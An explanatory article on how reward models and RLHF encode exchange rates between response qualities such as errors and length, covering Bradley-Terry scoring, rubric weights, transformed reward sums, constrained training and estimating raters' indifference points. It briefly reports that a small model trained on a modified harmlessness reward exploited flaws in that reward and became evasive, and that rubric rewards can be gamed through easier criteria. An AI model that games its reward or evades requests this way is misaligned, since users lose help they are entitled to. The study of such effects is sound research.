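# Trade-off indifference points in learned reward functions and preference aggregation

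## Indifference points and how reward models are learned

An indifference point is the most of one quality that a chooser would give up for one unit of another. Suppose someone asks a chat assistant for a short history of the Panama Canal and gets two answers. One is 300 words long and dates the canal's opening to 1912. The other gives the correct year, 1914, and is otherwise just as good, but is 500 words long. A reader in a hurry may prefer the short answer and a schoolteacher the long one. A reader who finds the two equally good has an indifference point of 200 extra words per error corrected. This reader would prefer the correct answer if it were only 150 words longer than the other, but not if it were 250 words longer.

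The same number is also an exchange rate between errors and length, since removing one error offsets 200 extra words. Exchange rates can vary with the amounts involved. Someone might accept 200 extra words to remove the only error in an answer, but far fewer to go from nine errors to eight.

Developers train language models on choices like this one. A reward model is a function that gives each response to a prompt a single number meant to reflect human preference. Developers fit it to comparisons that people, called raters, have made between pairs of responses. If both errors and length affect the number, the reward model contains an exchange rate between them, even if nobody asked the raters how many words an error is worth. To extract that rate and know whose it is, we first need to know what such numbers can mean. Decision theorists worked out much of this long before language models existed.

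### Utility functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from one relation, "at least as preferable as". A chooser is indifferent between A and B when each is at least as preferable as the other. Preferences are complete if the chooser can compare any two options. They are transitive if, whenever B is at least as preferable as A and C is at least as preferable as B, C is at least as preferable as A. When both conditions hold over a finite set of options, there is a utility function for that chooser, which assigns higher numbers to better options and the same number to equally good ones.

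Such numbers may carry only ordinal information, meaning which option is better. In that case 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 500 describe the same chooser. Cardinal information also includes how much better an option is, and averaging requires it. In an example from the encyclopedia entry, one coin toss leads to options with utilities 2 and 4, and another to options with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the order of the four options the same, but the second toss now averages 5 and looks better.

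Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, derived cardinal information from choices between gambles. Suppose a person prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until they are indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the utility scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The utilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could then be 0, 0.75 and 1, or they could be 1, 4 and 5, which we get by multiplying the first set by four and adding one. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant is called a positive affine transformation, and it preserves all of the person's preferences, including those over gambles.

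An indifference point requires very little of this machinery. A reader's judgment that the two Panama answers are equally good is ordinal, so it holds under any renumbering that keeps better options above worse ones. A reward model must contain more than ordinal information, because the training that uses it maximises an average.

### From raters' choices to a trained model

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which goes back to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. A developer first takes a language model that only continues text and trains it on questions with good answers until it answers questions itself. The developer then trains a reward model and uses its scores to train the language model further.

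To train a reward model, the developer collects prompts, samples two responses to each, and asks raters to choose between them. Some interfaces let raters declare a tie. The one Anthropic used for early versions of its Claude models had an eight-point scale, running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no neutral option. Most of this detail is not used in training. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject that almost everyone reduces the answers to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, so a rater who finds the 500-word answer slightly better leaves the same record as one who finds it far better. Meta tried to keep the strength of preference when it trained Llama 2 by adding a term that required a wider gap in score where raters had felt strongly. It dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

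If the records hold only winners and losers, the information about distance has to come from somewhere else, and it comes from how often one kind of response beats another. The link is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each response a hidden positive strength p, and sets the chance that response A beats response B at

P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

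A response of strength 3 beats a response of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward r, so that p = exp(r), turns the formula into

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ gives 50% when two rewards are equal, 73% when the gap between them is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that this is the binary logit model, which economists have long used to study how people choose between products or routes to work. Much of what economists know about measuring trade-offs therefore carries over to reward models.

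A developer who averages Bradley-Terry scores as if they were utilities is assuming that two different measures of preference agree, and there is no general reason why they should. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured the distance between options by the risks a chooser would accept. The Bradley-Terry model measures it by how inconsistently raters choose. A gap of 2 means that a rater picks the better response 88 times in 100. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert grants that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in theory allows designers to work with a single utility function, but doubts that its conditions hold for raters, whose preferences drift while they label and depend on how the interface presents the options.

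The fitting itself is simple. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number. For each pair in the data, the training computes the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and adjusts the network to make the average loss smaller. If the chosen response already scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. At equal scores it is 0.69, and if the chosen response scores 2 points lower it is 2.13, so the pairs that the model has the wrong way round pull hardest on it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Developers commonly go through the data only once, since further passes risk overfitting.

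The same pair of responses rarely appears twice in preference data, so a reward model can't learn a separate win rate for each pair. It has to fit the choices using features that many responses share, such as errors, length and tone. This is how it learns an exchange rate between errors and length from raters' choices between whole answers. If corrected answers tend to win when they are 100 words longer and lose when they are 400 words longer, a model that fits the choices well will score corrected and uncorrected answers equally at some length difference in between.

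In the last stage the language model generates responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, because the reward model is only reliable for responses somewhat like those it learned from. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Rawat gives the exact solution. The ideal trained model produces each response with a probability proportional to

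(probability under the starting model) × exp(r / λ).

His example has two possible "responses", keeping a bus engine or replacing it. The starting model keeps a low-mileage engine 60% of the time. With rewards of 1 for keeping and −0.5 for replacing, and λ at 0.5, the trained model keeps that engine 97% of the time.

The formula also implies that training doesn't change the language model's relative odds of giving two responses to a prompt if they have the same reward, because the exponential factor is the same for both. If the reward model's indifference point is 200 words per error, training makes the corrected answer more likely relative to the flawed one when the correction adds 150 words and less likely when it adds 250. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, but it pushes the odds in these directions.

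RLHF is now only one part of the training a language model receives after its initial training on text. Lambert now places it beside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits mathematics and code because a program can check the result. Developers still use preference data for tone, format, length and other qualities that have no single correct answer. Some also skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. This method still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with a reward calculated from how much training has changed each response's probability, so the reward still implies exchange rates.

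### Shifting and rescaling the scores

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. The zero point therefore cannot be determined from the data, and statisticians set it by convention. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) lists two common conventions, which are to make all the utilities sum to zero or to set one item's utility to zero.

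RLHF allows even more freedom than this, since raters compare responses to the same prompt, and each prompt can have its own constant. Rawat's engine example shows this. He takes the ideal trained model and works backwards to the rewards. For the low-mileage engine, the original rewards were 1 and −0.5, and he recovers 0.2391 and −1.2609. For a high-mileage engine, the original rewards were 0.2 and −0.5, and he recovers 0.3008 and −0.3992. The gaps of 1.5 and 0.7 are unchanged, but the first pair of rewards has shifted down and the second has shifted up. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, draws the practical consequence that if raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

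A reward of 4 should not be read as "twice as good" as a reward of 2, because shifting the zero point changes the ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* notes that ratios of distances from a particular option would be meaningful if one could argue that the option deserves a utility of zero, but reward models come with no such option.

Ratios of utility differences, however, stay the same when every utility u is replaced by a·u + b, with a positive. The b cancels in each difference, and the a cancels in the ratio. For example, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on both the holiday scale of 0, 0.75 and 1 and the scale of 1, 4 and 5.

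An exchange rate is a ratio of this kind. Suppose the reader who would accept 200 extra words per error is bothered equally by each extra hundred words. If the 300-word answer with the wrong year has a utility of 0, the same answer with the correct year could have a utility of 2, and the flawed answer with a hundred words of padding a utility of −1. Correcting the error raises utility by 2 and adding a hundred words lowers it by 1, so the exchange rate is 200 words per error. Multiplying every utility by three and adding ten gives 10, 16 and 7. The correction now raises utility by 6 and the padding lowers it by 3, so the rate is still 200 words per error. *Multinomial Choice Models*, a set of lecture slides on the statistics of choice, calls this ratio willingness to pay when it is measured in money, and calculates it by dividing an attribute's weight in the utility function by the weight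 of income.

Doubling all of a person's utilities leaves their preferences unchanged, but in the Bradley-Terry formula it turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2, which raises the probability of choosing the preferred option from 73% to 88%. Heiss, in an article on logit models for the *Stata Journal*, explains how both can be true. These models treat a choice as the result of utility plus random noise. Multiplying both by the same positive number changes no probabilities, so the modeller has to fix the unit. The Bradley-Terry model does this by holding the size of the noise constant. As a result, raters who choose more consistently appear to have larger utilities.

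### Three raters

A small example with three raters makes these quantities easier to follow. All of them judge answers against the same reference answer. Let e be the number of errors removed and w the number of extra words, in hundreds. Rater i has the utility function

uᵢ = sᵢ(kᵢe − w).

The number kᵢ is the rater's indifference point, in hundreds of words per error. The three raters have k = 1, k = 2 and k = 9. The positive number sᵢ is the rater's choice scale, which measures how sharply their answers change as the utility difference grows.

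An answer with one fewer error and w hundred more words than the reference answer has utility sᵢ(kᵢ − w), and the reference answer has utility zero. The two are equal when w = kᵢ, whatever the value of sᵢ, so kᵢ is the indifference point. In the Panama case w is 2, so the rater with k = 1 leans towards the short answer with the wrong year, the rater with k = 2 has no preference, and the rater with k = 9 would favour the corrected answer even if it were another 600 words longer.

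The effect of s is clearest when k is fixed. The table sets k = 2 and gives the Bradley-Terry probability of picking the corrected answer, first for an erratic rater and then for a consistent one.

| Extra words | s = 0.5 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 98% |
| 100 | 62% | 88% |
| 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 300 | 38% | 12% |
| 400 | 27% | 2% |

Both columns cross 50% at 200 words.

A rater can care a lot about errors and length and still have a low s. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, attribute differences in scale to factors that a model leaves out. If a person's choices depend heavily on factors the researcher has not recorded, the weights on all the recorded factors shrink together. In a model that contains only errors and length, a rater who is tired or easily swayed by an answer's tone would have a low s.

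For the same reason, it is a mistake to compare raters by the weight on errors alone, which is sᵢkᵢ. If the rater with k = 1 has a scale of 3 and the rater with k = 2 has a scale of 0.5, their weights on errors are 3 and 1. The first rater seems to care three times as much about accuracy but would give up only half as many words for it. Dividing by the weight on length, sᵢ, removes the scale and recovers the k values, 1 and 2.

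The example is deliberately simple. Every error lowers utility by the same amount, and so does each additional hundred words by its own fixed amount. Length can only lower utility, although Lambert lists a length-related bias among the known problems of RLHF, and real raters may well prefer longer answers. The utility function also assumes that a k exists for each rater.

A developer can't observe k directly and has to estimate it from a limited number of choices by each rater, some of them careless. How precisely can this be done for one rater, and what happens if the rater's rate depends on the prompt or on how the question is asked? It is also unclear what a single k for all three raters would mean. They agree that errors and padding are bad, but the rates at which they trade one against the other differ by a factor of nine. We can't tell from their utility functions whether a hundred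 words of padding bother one rater more than another, because each function has its own arbitrary unit. Perhaps every group rate relies on a hidden assumption about that comparison, or perhaps some group rates can be defined without one.

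## How a reward function sets the rate of exchange between qualities

In the three-rater example, the exchange rate between errors and length stands in the formula as k. The reward functions that developers use for training seldom contain such a number, but we can still derive their exchange rates. Suppose a reward R depends on two qualities, a and b. Write Rₐ for the amount by which R rises per extra unit of a, and R_b for the same amount per extra unit of b. A response that gains one unit of a can then lose Rₐ / R_b units of b before its reward drops below where it started, so this ratio of sensitivities is the exchange rate. (For large changes the rule is exact only if the sensitivities stay constant.)

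### A single learned score

An ordinary reward model takes in text and has no separate input for errors or length, so a developer has to find its sensitivity to each by changing responses and watching the score. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the long answers may also be more accurate or better formatted. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) instead defines sensitivity to a quality as a causal effect, the average change in score when a response gains that quality and everything else about it stays the same.

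The method estimates this effect by having a language model rewrite each response to change only the chosen quality. The rewrites also make unintended changes, and GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos. The method therefore has the model rewrite the new version to restore the original quality, then compares the two rewrites, which both have clean spelling. The estimate is provably right on average if the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and add to the score separately from the quality under study.

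Dividing one such effect by another gives an average exchange rate, which may not match the rate on any individual prompt. Suppose that correcting an error always adds 2 to the score, while a hundred extra words lower it by 1 on a factual question and by 0.25 on a request for an essay. The rates are 200 words per error on the first prompt and 800 on the second. Averaged over both prompts, a hundred extra words lower the score by 0.625, which gives 320 words per error, and this is the rate on neither prompt. Reber and colleagues also warn that a quality's effect can differ substantially between responses that already have it and responses that lack it. These two averages can differ only because they cover different responses, since the score gap between two given responses is the same size whichever one we start from. This differs from the asymmetry in human choices, where losing something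 can hurt more than gaining it pleases.

*DynaCF* (2026) tests one pair of responses at a time. It neutralises the formatting, verbosity or tone of the response preferred in the training data, while keeping the content, and checks whether the reward model now scores the rejected response higher. If it does, the surface feature contributed more to the preferred response's score than the original gap between the two scores.

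Sensitivities are comparable only within one model because reward models can score on different scales. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting reward models, compares two models on the same kinds of response pairs. The typical score gap between the preferred and rejected responses was 4 to 10 units for Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. Dividing one sensitivity by another from the same model cancels the unit, so the two models' exchange rates can still be compared.

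### Weighted sums of separate scores

A developer can also score each quality separately and add up the results:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

One point of the first score is then worth w₁ / w₂ points of the second, at every level of both. Each score is measured on its own scale, so the scales matter as much as the weights. If accuracy runs from 1 to 5 and brevity from 0 to 100, equal weights make raising accuracy from 1 to 5 worth 4 points of brevity.

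*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, which follows this plan. ArmoRM predicts 19 separate ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a small second network sets their weights from the prompt alone. The weights are never negative and sum to 1, but they change from prompt to prompt, and so do the exchange rates. On a prompt that could easily draw an unsafe answer, safety might get a weight of 0.6 and helpfulness 0.2, so a point of safety would be worth three points of helpfulness. On a mathematics problem, the weights might be 0.05 and 0.5, so a point of safety would be worth a tenth of a point of helpfulness. These numbers are invented, but the contrast is the paper's reason for rejecting fixed weights. The developers fitted the weighting network to pairs of preferred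 and rejected responses with the Bradley-Terry loss, so these rates do come from choices between whole answers.

ArmoRM's exchange rate between quality and verbosity comes instead from a statistical correction. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, and non-negative weights would have passed this bias on to the final score. The developers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from every other rating, choosing the multiple that brought the correlation with verbosity to zero on a reference data set. The resulting exchange rate depends on the statistics of that data set rather than on a preference any rater expressed. If some longer answers in the data were more helpful because they contained more, the correction removes that link along with the bias.

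Later designs combine the two approaches. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a model that computes attribute scores and one overall preference score from the same network.

### Rubrics

Much of the recent work with separate scores uses rubrics, which are checklists written for a particular prompt or type of task. A language model marks each criterion, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as a weighted sum of the marks. In the standard version, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets out, each mark is 0 or 1, and criteria for behaviour to avoid have negative weights. The developer divides the sum by the total of the positive weights and limits the result to the range 0 to 1.

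A rubric for the Panama Canal question might give 5 points for the correct opening year, 3 for mentioning the earlier French attempt and 2 for staying under 400 words. The correct year is then worth as much as the other two criteria together, so an answer that has only the year right scores 0.5, and so does an answer that gets the year wrong but meets the other two. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation and warns that a response can recover the reward for a missed critical criterion by satisfying easier ones.

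When the criteria in such a rubric are yes-or-no, the weights determine only which criterion wins, and the cut-off determines how many extra words correcting an error can justify. Correcting the year in the 300-word answer gains 5 points and loses at most 2 for the added length, so the corrected answer wins even at 5,000 words. If the length criterion carried 6 points, the corrected answer would win up to the 400-word limit and lose beyond it. The indifference point would then be about 100 extra words, and raising the 6 points to 60 would not move it.

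Some systems replace the judge's yes-or-no mark with its confidence, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities of answering "yes" and "no". Criteria with equal weights can then have unequal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's effective coefficient is its weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average score for responses that meet the criterion and its average score for those that do not. With Mistral-7B as the judge, this gap averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. Two equally weighted criteria with gaps of 31 and 13 would therefore trade at about 2.4 to 1.

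Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gap would correct the average exchange rate, but it can make the rankings less accurate. Fan and colleagues tested this rescaling using the true labels. They counted a ranking as correct if responses that met more criteria came out higher, which implies a one-to-one exchange rate between criteria, so equal gaps should have helped. But rescaling lowered the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3% on one data set and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Part of the loss occurs because dividing by a small gap also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. A developer with a noisy judge may therefore have to accept the wrong average exchange rate to get more rankings right. Fan and colleagues' own method leaves the gaps unequal and caps how far any one criterion can separate two responses.

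Other developers do not use a plain sum. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, a confirmed violation of a "pitfall" criterion cancels the credit for the final answer and every other criterion, so strengths elsewhere cannot make up for it. *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents, gives a whole dimension of the rubric a penalty score if the agent breaks a non-negotiable rule. Its dimension weights lie between 0 and 3 and differ by type of training example. The developers chose them by comparing the performance of versions with different weights. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticizes flat sums for ignoring how criteria depend on one another. In the canal example, a flat sum could reward an answer for clearly explaining the significance of a wrong date.

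*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) replaces the sum of points with a statistical model from educational testing, which treats the pattern of met and unmet criteria as evidence about one underlying quality. In the standard two-parameter version, a criterion counts in proportion to how sharply it separates strong responses from weak ones. The exchange rate between two criteria then depends on how informative each one is. A criterion that everyone cares about would count for little if nearly every response passed or failed it at random. Across four benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with this reward scored 1.7 points higher than the baseline.

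A developer can also have the judge combine the marks without an explicit formula. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares the explicit weighted sum with an implicit version, in which the judge receives all the criteria, with their weights given as verbal categories, and returns a single number. The developer no longer has to tune weights, but the exchange rates are again hidden inside a learned score, and finding them takes the same rewriting experiments.

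### Curved combinations

A weighted sum values the tenth point of helpfulness as highly as the first. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, wanted a reward that counts improvements to a poor quality for more than improvements to a good one. For each quality they take z, the response's Bradley-Terry score minus the score of a reference response to the same prompt, and then add the results of a log-sigmoid transformation:

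u = log σ(z₁) + log σ(z₂).

Since σ(z) is the Bradley-Terry probability that a response beats the reference response, they treat it as the probability that the response is good in that respect. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so if the judgments on the two qualities are independent for a given response, u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in both respects.

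The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which equals σ(−z), and the exchange rate between two qualities is the ratio of their slopes. If a response has z = 2 on helpfulness and z = −1 on harmlessness, the slopes are σ(−2) ≈ 0.12 and σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so a unit of helpfulness is worth about 0.16 units of harmlessness. In the table, harmlessness stays at −1 and helpfulness varies.

| Helpfulness, z | Slope | Worth of one unit, in units of harmlessness |
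|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The paper gives an example of two responses with the same summed Bradley-Terry score. The first has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, while the second has a 99% chance on one quality and 45% on the other. The first has an 81% chance of being good in both respects, and the second about 45%. Training on the transformed sum therefore favours the first by a factor of about 1.8, while training on the plain sum would leave their relative odds unchanged.

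The reference score acts as a weight. Raising it for one quality lowers z and makes the slope steeper, so a gain in that quality counts for more. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues therefore add the transformed scores without weights. To emphasize helpfulness more in reinforcement learning, they raised its reference score from the median for the starting model's answers to the 75th percentile. In tests with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the transformed sum improved both qualities together more often than the best weighted sums did at a similar distance from the starting model.

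Subtracting a reference from the same prompt also cancels the arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry data leave undetermined for each prompt, but it does not fix the unit of the scores. If the raters had chosen twice as consistently, all their score gaps would double, the scores of 2 and −1 would become 4 and −2, and the exchange rate would fall from 0.16 to 0.02. In a curved combination, the raters' consistency therefore affects how much of one quality the reward will trade for another, even if their indifference points stay the same.

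Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took their curve from economics. The Inada conditions are assumptions about the utility of a good such as bread: more is always better, each extra piece adds less than the last, the benefit of a further piece shrinks towards zero as the supply grows, and the first crumb is immensely valuable. Their transformation has a threshold τ. Below it, the transformed score is a straight line with slope β. Above it, the curve flattens at a rate that a third parameter, γ, controls. A search over a small set of values selected τ = 0, β = 2 and γ = 1, which gives

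- 2r when the harmlessness score r is zero or less,
- ln(r + 1) when r is above zero.

They transformed only harmlessness and added the untransformed helpfulness score. A unit of harmlessness is therefore worth 2 units of helpfulness for any response below the threshold, half a unit at r = 1 and a quarter at r = 3. Because the rate is constant below the threshold, the transformation does not make the first small amount of harmlessness immensely valuable.

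The experiments used a model with 2 billion parameters and a larger language model as the judge. The new model won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons that had a winner against a model trained on the plain sum. The judge called 55% of the harmlessness comparisons ties, so the new model won about 34% of them all and lost about 11%. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that had a winner.

In one follow-up test, the researchers set β to 1 and kept the flattening above the threshold. The win rate on helpfulness fell to 7% because the model had become evasive. The reward alone would lead us to expect a more helpful model, since a unit of harmlessness is never worth more in this version than in the plain sum, and is worth less above the threshold. A reward's exchange rates evidently aren't enough to predict what training will produce, at least in a small model that can exploit flaws in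 its reward.

### Limits that act as prices

Instead of choosing a rate, a developer can set a minimum. Suppose training is to make average helpfulness H as high as possible while average safety S stays at or above a limit c. The standard way to solve such a problem is to add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier μ, and to maximise

H + μ(S − c).

The Lagrange multiplier μ is an exchange rate. At the solution, the model behaves as if one unit of safety were worth μ units of helpfulness. A training algorithm can find μ by raising it while average safety is below the required minimum and lowering it, but never below zero, while average safety is above that minimum.

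Suppose the most helpful model that reaches safety level S has a helpfulness of 10 − S², for S of zero or more. If a limit requires a safety level of at least c, raising it slightly reduces helpfulness by about 2c times the increase. The exchange rate is therefore 2 units of helpfulness per unit of safety at a limit of 1, and 4 at a limit of 2. At a limit of 0 the rate is zero, because the most helpful model meets that limit anyway. If better methods halved the helpfulness lost to safety, making helpfulness 10 − S²/2, the rate at a limit of 2 would fall from 4 to 2.

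The developer in this example never asked a rater how much helpfulness a unit of safety is worth. Raters may have supplied the comparisons behind both scores, but the exchange rate μ depends on the limit and on what the model can do, so it would be a mistake to read μ as anyone's preference. The limit also needs a justification. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues mention a 2023 method by Moskovitz and colleagues that trains with a threshold for each reward, and note that finding the thresholds relied on queries to a ground truth.

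A limit on the average is weaker than a veto like the one in *V-Rubrics*, because the model can still give an unsafe answer to one prompt and offset it with safer answers to others, at the exchange rate μ.

### The trained model's indifference point

Two responses are at the reward's indifference point when they score the same. For the trained model, the corresponding point is where it is equally likely to give either one, and the two points usually differ. The difference comes from the penalty of strength λ for moving away from the starting model, also called the reference model. If ref₁ and ref₂ are the two responses' probabilities under that model, the exact solution from Rawat's survey makes them equally likely after training when

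r₁ − r₂ = λ ln(ref₂ / ref₁).

If the reference model is twenty times as likely to give the second response as the first, and λ is 0.1, the first response needs a reward advantage of 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.30, to offset the difference in likelihood.

For the reader with k = 2, we can express this as a number of words if the reference model is twenty times as likely to produce the short answer with the wrong year as the longer correct one. With a choice scale of s = 1, the corrected answer's reward advantage is 2 − w, which equals 0.30 when w is 1.7. The trained model therefore switches at 170 extra words, while the reward function's indifference point is 200. The model switches at 140 words with s = 0.5 and at 185 with s = 2. The choice scale therefore affects where the model switches, even though it cancels out of the reward's exchange rate.

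The reference probabilities here should be for kinds of answer, such as all short answers with the wrong year that earn the same reward. The probability of one exact text is the product of its tokens' probabilities (tokens are words or parts of words), so a text that is 200 words longer is usually less likely by a factor far greater than twenty.

Whether a shift of 0.30 matters depends on the reward's scale. It is small compared with Skywork's typical gaps of 4 to 10, but larger than ArmoRM's typical gaps of 0.02 to 0.10. *IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026) makes the same point about a related penalty, for distance from preferred outcomes rather than from a reference model. In its example, one action earns a reward of 1 and has a distance of ln 4, while another has zero reward and zero distance. The best choice switches from the first to the second when the penalty's weight exceeds 1 / ln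 4, or about 0.72. Multiplying the reward by ten would move the switch to about 7.2, so the effect of a weight of 1 depends on the reward's scale.

Some current systems still use the penalty. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) describes one that trains with a reference model and several rewards at once. The system also combines rewards in a newer way, which changes the exchange rates again.

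*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) modifies Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm. In GRPO, the model writes several responses to each prompt and learns from how far each response's total reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Dividing the total does not change the exchange rates between rewards. GDPO instead divides each reward by its own standard deviation before applying the weights, so the rate between two rewards becomes (w₁ / σ₁) / (w₂ / σ₂), where σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations.

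Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem, of which one is correct and eight are within a length limit. With equal weights on correctness and length, being correct counts for about 2.1 times as much as being short enough, because normalisation divides each score by its spread, and correctness has the smaller spread when correct answers are rare. Suppose that later in training half of the answers are correct and all but one are short enough. Being short enough then counts for about 2.1 times as much as being correct, even though the weights are the same. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, proves more generally that two responses with equal weighted sums can receive different training signals under this kind of normalisation.

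Liu and colleagues also tested whether changing a weight changes behaviour. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. At equal weights, a long correct answer and a short wrong one earn the same total reward, and lowering the length weight favours the correct one. Yet cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by no more than 1.3 percentage points under either training algorithm. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns to write shorter answers much more easily than it learns to solve harder problems, so it earns the length reward at almost any positive weight.

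A reward that kept the model from trading correctness for length worked better. When a response earned the length reward only if it was also correct, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With this condition, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of over-long answers.

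## Estimating an indifference point from one rater's choices

Knowing a reward function's exchange rate doesn't tell a developer whether any rater would accept it. The developer can measure one rater's rate directly by offering a series of choices between a flawed answer and a version with one fewer error but w hundred more words. The developer varies w to find the value at which the rater picks the longer version half the time.

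Suppose the rater picks it 73% of the time at 100 extra words, 50% at 200 and 27% at 300. In the model from the three-rater example, the probability of picking it is p = σ(s(k − w)), which is the same as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = sk − sw.

The left-hand side, called the log-odds, equals 1, 0 and −1 at the three lengths. It falls by 1 with each extra hundred words, so s = 1, and it reaches zero at w = 2, so k = 2. With real data, the developer fits this line to the individual choices by logistic regression. Reward models learn in the same way, but this line has only two parameters, s and k.

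If the fitted line is a − bw, the indifference point is a / b. The choice scale cancels because it multiplies both a and b.

### How many choices it takes

The percentages come from a limited number of choices, so the estimate of k has an error. Suppose the developer makes 20 offers at each of the three lengths. A standard approximation, the delta method, gives the standard error of the ratio:

SE(k) ≈ √(Var(a) + k² Var(b) − 2k Cov(a, b)) / b.

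For the rater with s = 1 this is 28 words, and the 95% interval runs from about 145 to 255 words per error.

The formula divides by the slope b, so the error is much larger for an erratic rater. With s = 0.25, the rater picks the corrected version 56%, 50% and 44% of the time. The standard error is 104 words, and the interval runs from about 0 to 400. This interval is too narrow, because the delta method is reliable only when the slope is well away from zero.

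Fieller's interval, another standard tool for ratios, avoids this problem. If κ is the true indifference point, then a − κb is zero, so the interval includes every κ for which the data are compatible with that. For the rater with s = 1, it runs from 124 to 276 words. For the erratic rater, it includes every number, even negative ones, because 60 such choices are too few to rule out that length makes no difference to this rater.

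Fieller's interval is bounded only when the slope differs significantly from zero. With offers at 100, 200 and 300 words, reaching significance takes roughly 30 choices at s = 1 and 375 at s = 0.25. With offers at 0, 200 and 400 words, it would take about 100 choices at s = 0.25.

Offers can also be too far apart. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives the variance formula for a logistic fit, in which each choice counts in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rater picks a given version. This weight is 0.25 at even odds but only 0.02 when the rater picks one version 98% of the time. If a rater accepts every offer at 100 words and refuses every offer at 300, the developer learns only that k lies between 100 and 300.

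These choices also don't show how much the rater cares. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, uses a similar model to study decisions under uncertainty and points out that choices depend only on the product of the chooser's sensitivity and the differences in utility. This doesn't affect the indifference point, but it matters when a developer has to compare improvements to answers on different subjects.

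### Comparing improvements across prompts

Training that improves a model's answer to one prompt can worsen its answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 held-out comparisons through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO). The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. A developer would therefore like to know, for example, whether correcting the Panama Canal's opening date in one answer is worth more than correcting the dose of a medicine in another.

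Raters only see pairs of answers to the same prompt, so they never compare these two corrections with each other. The Bradley-Terry model puts both on a common scale by assuming that the noise in raters' choices has a fixed size. This noise reverses a choice less often when the gap in utility is larger, so a correction that raters choose more consistently must be worth more.

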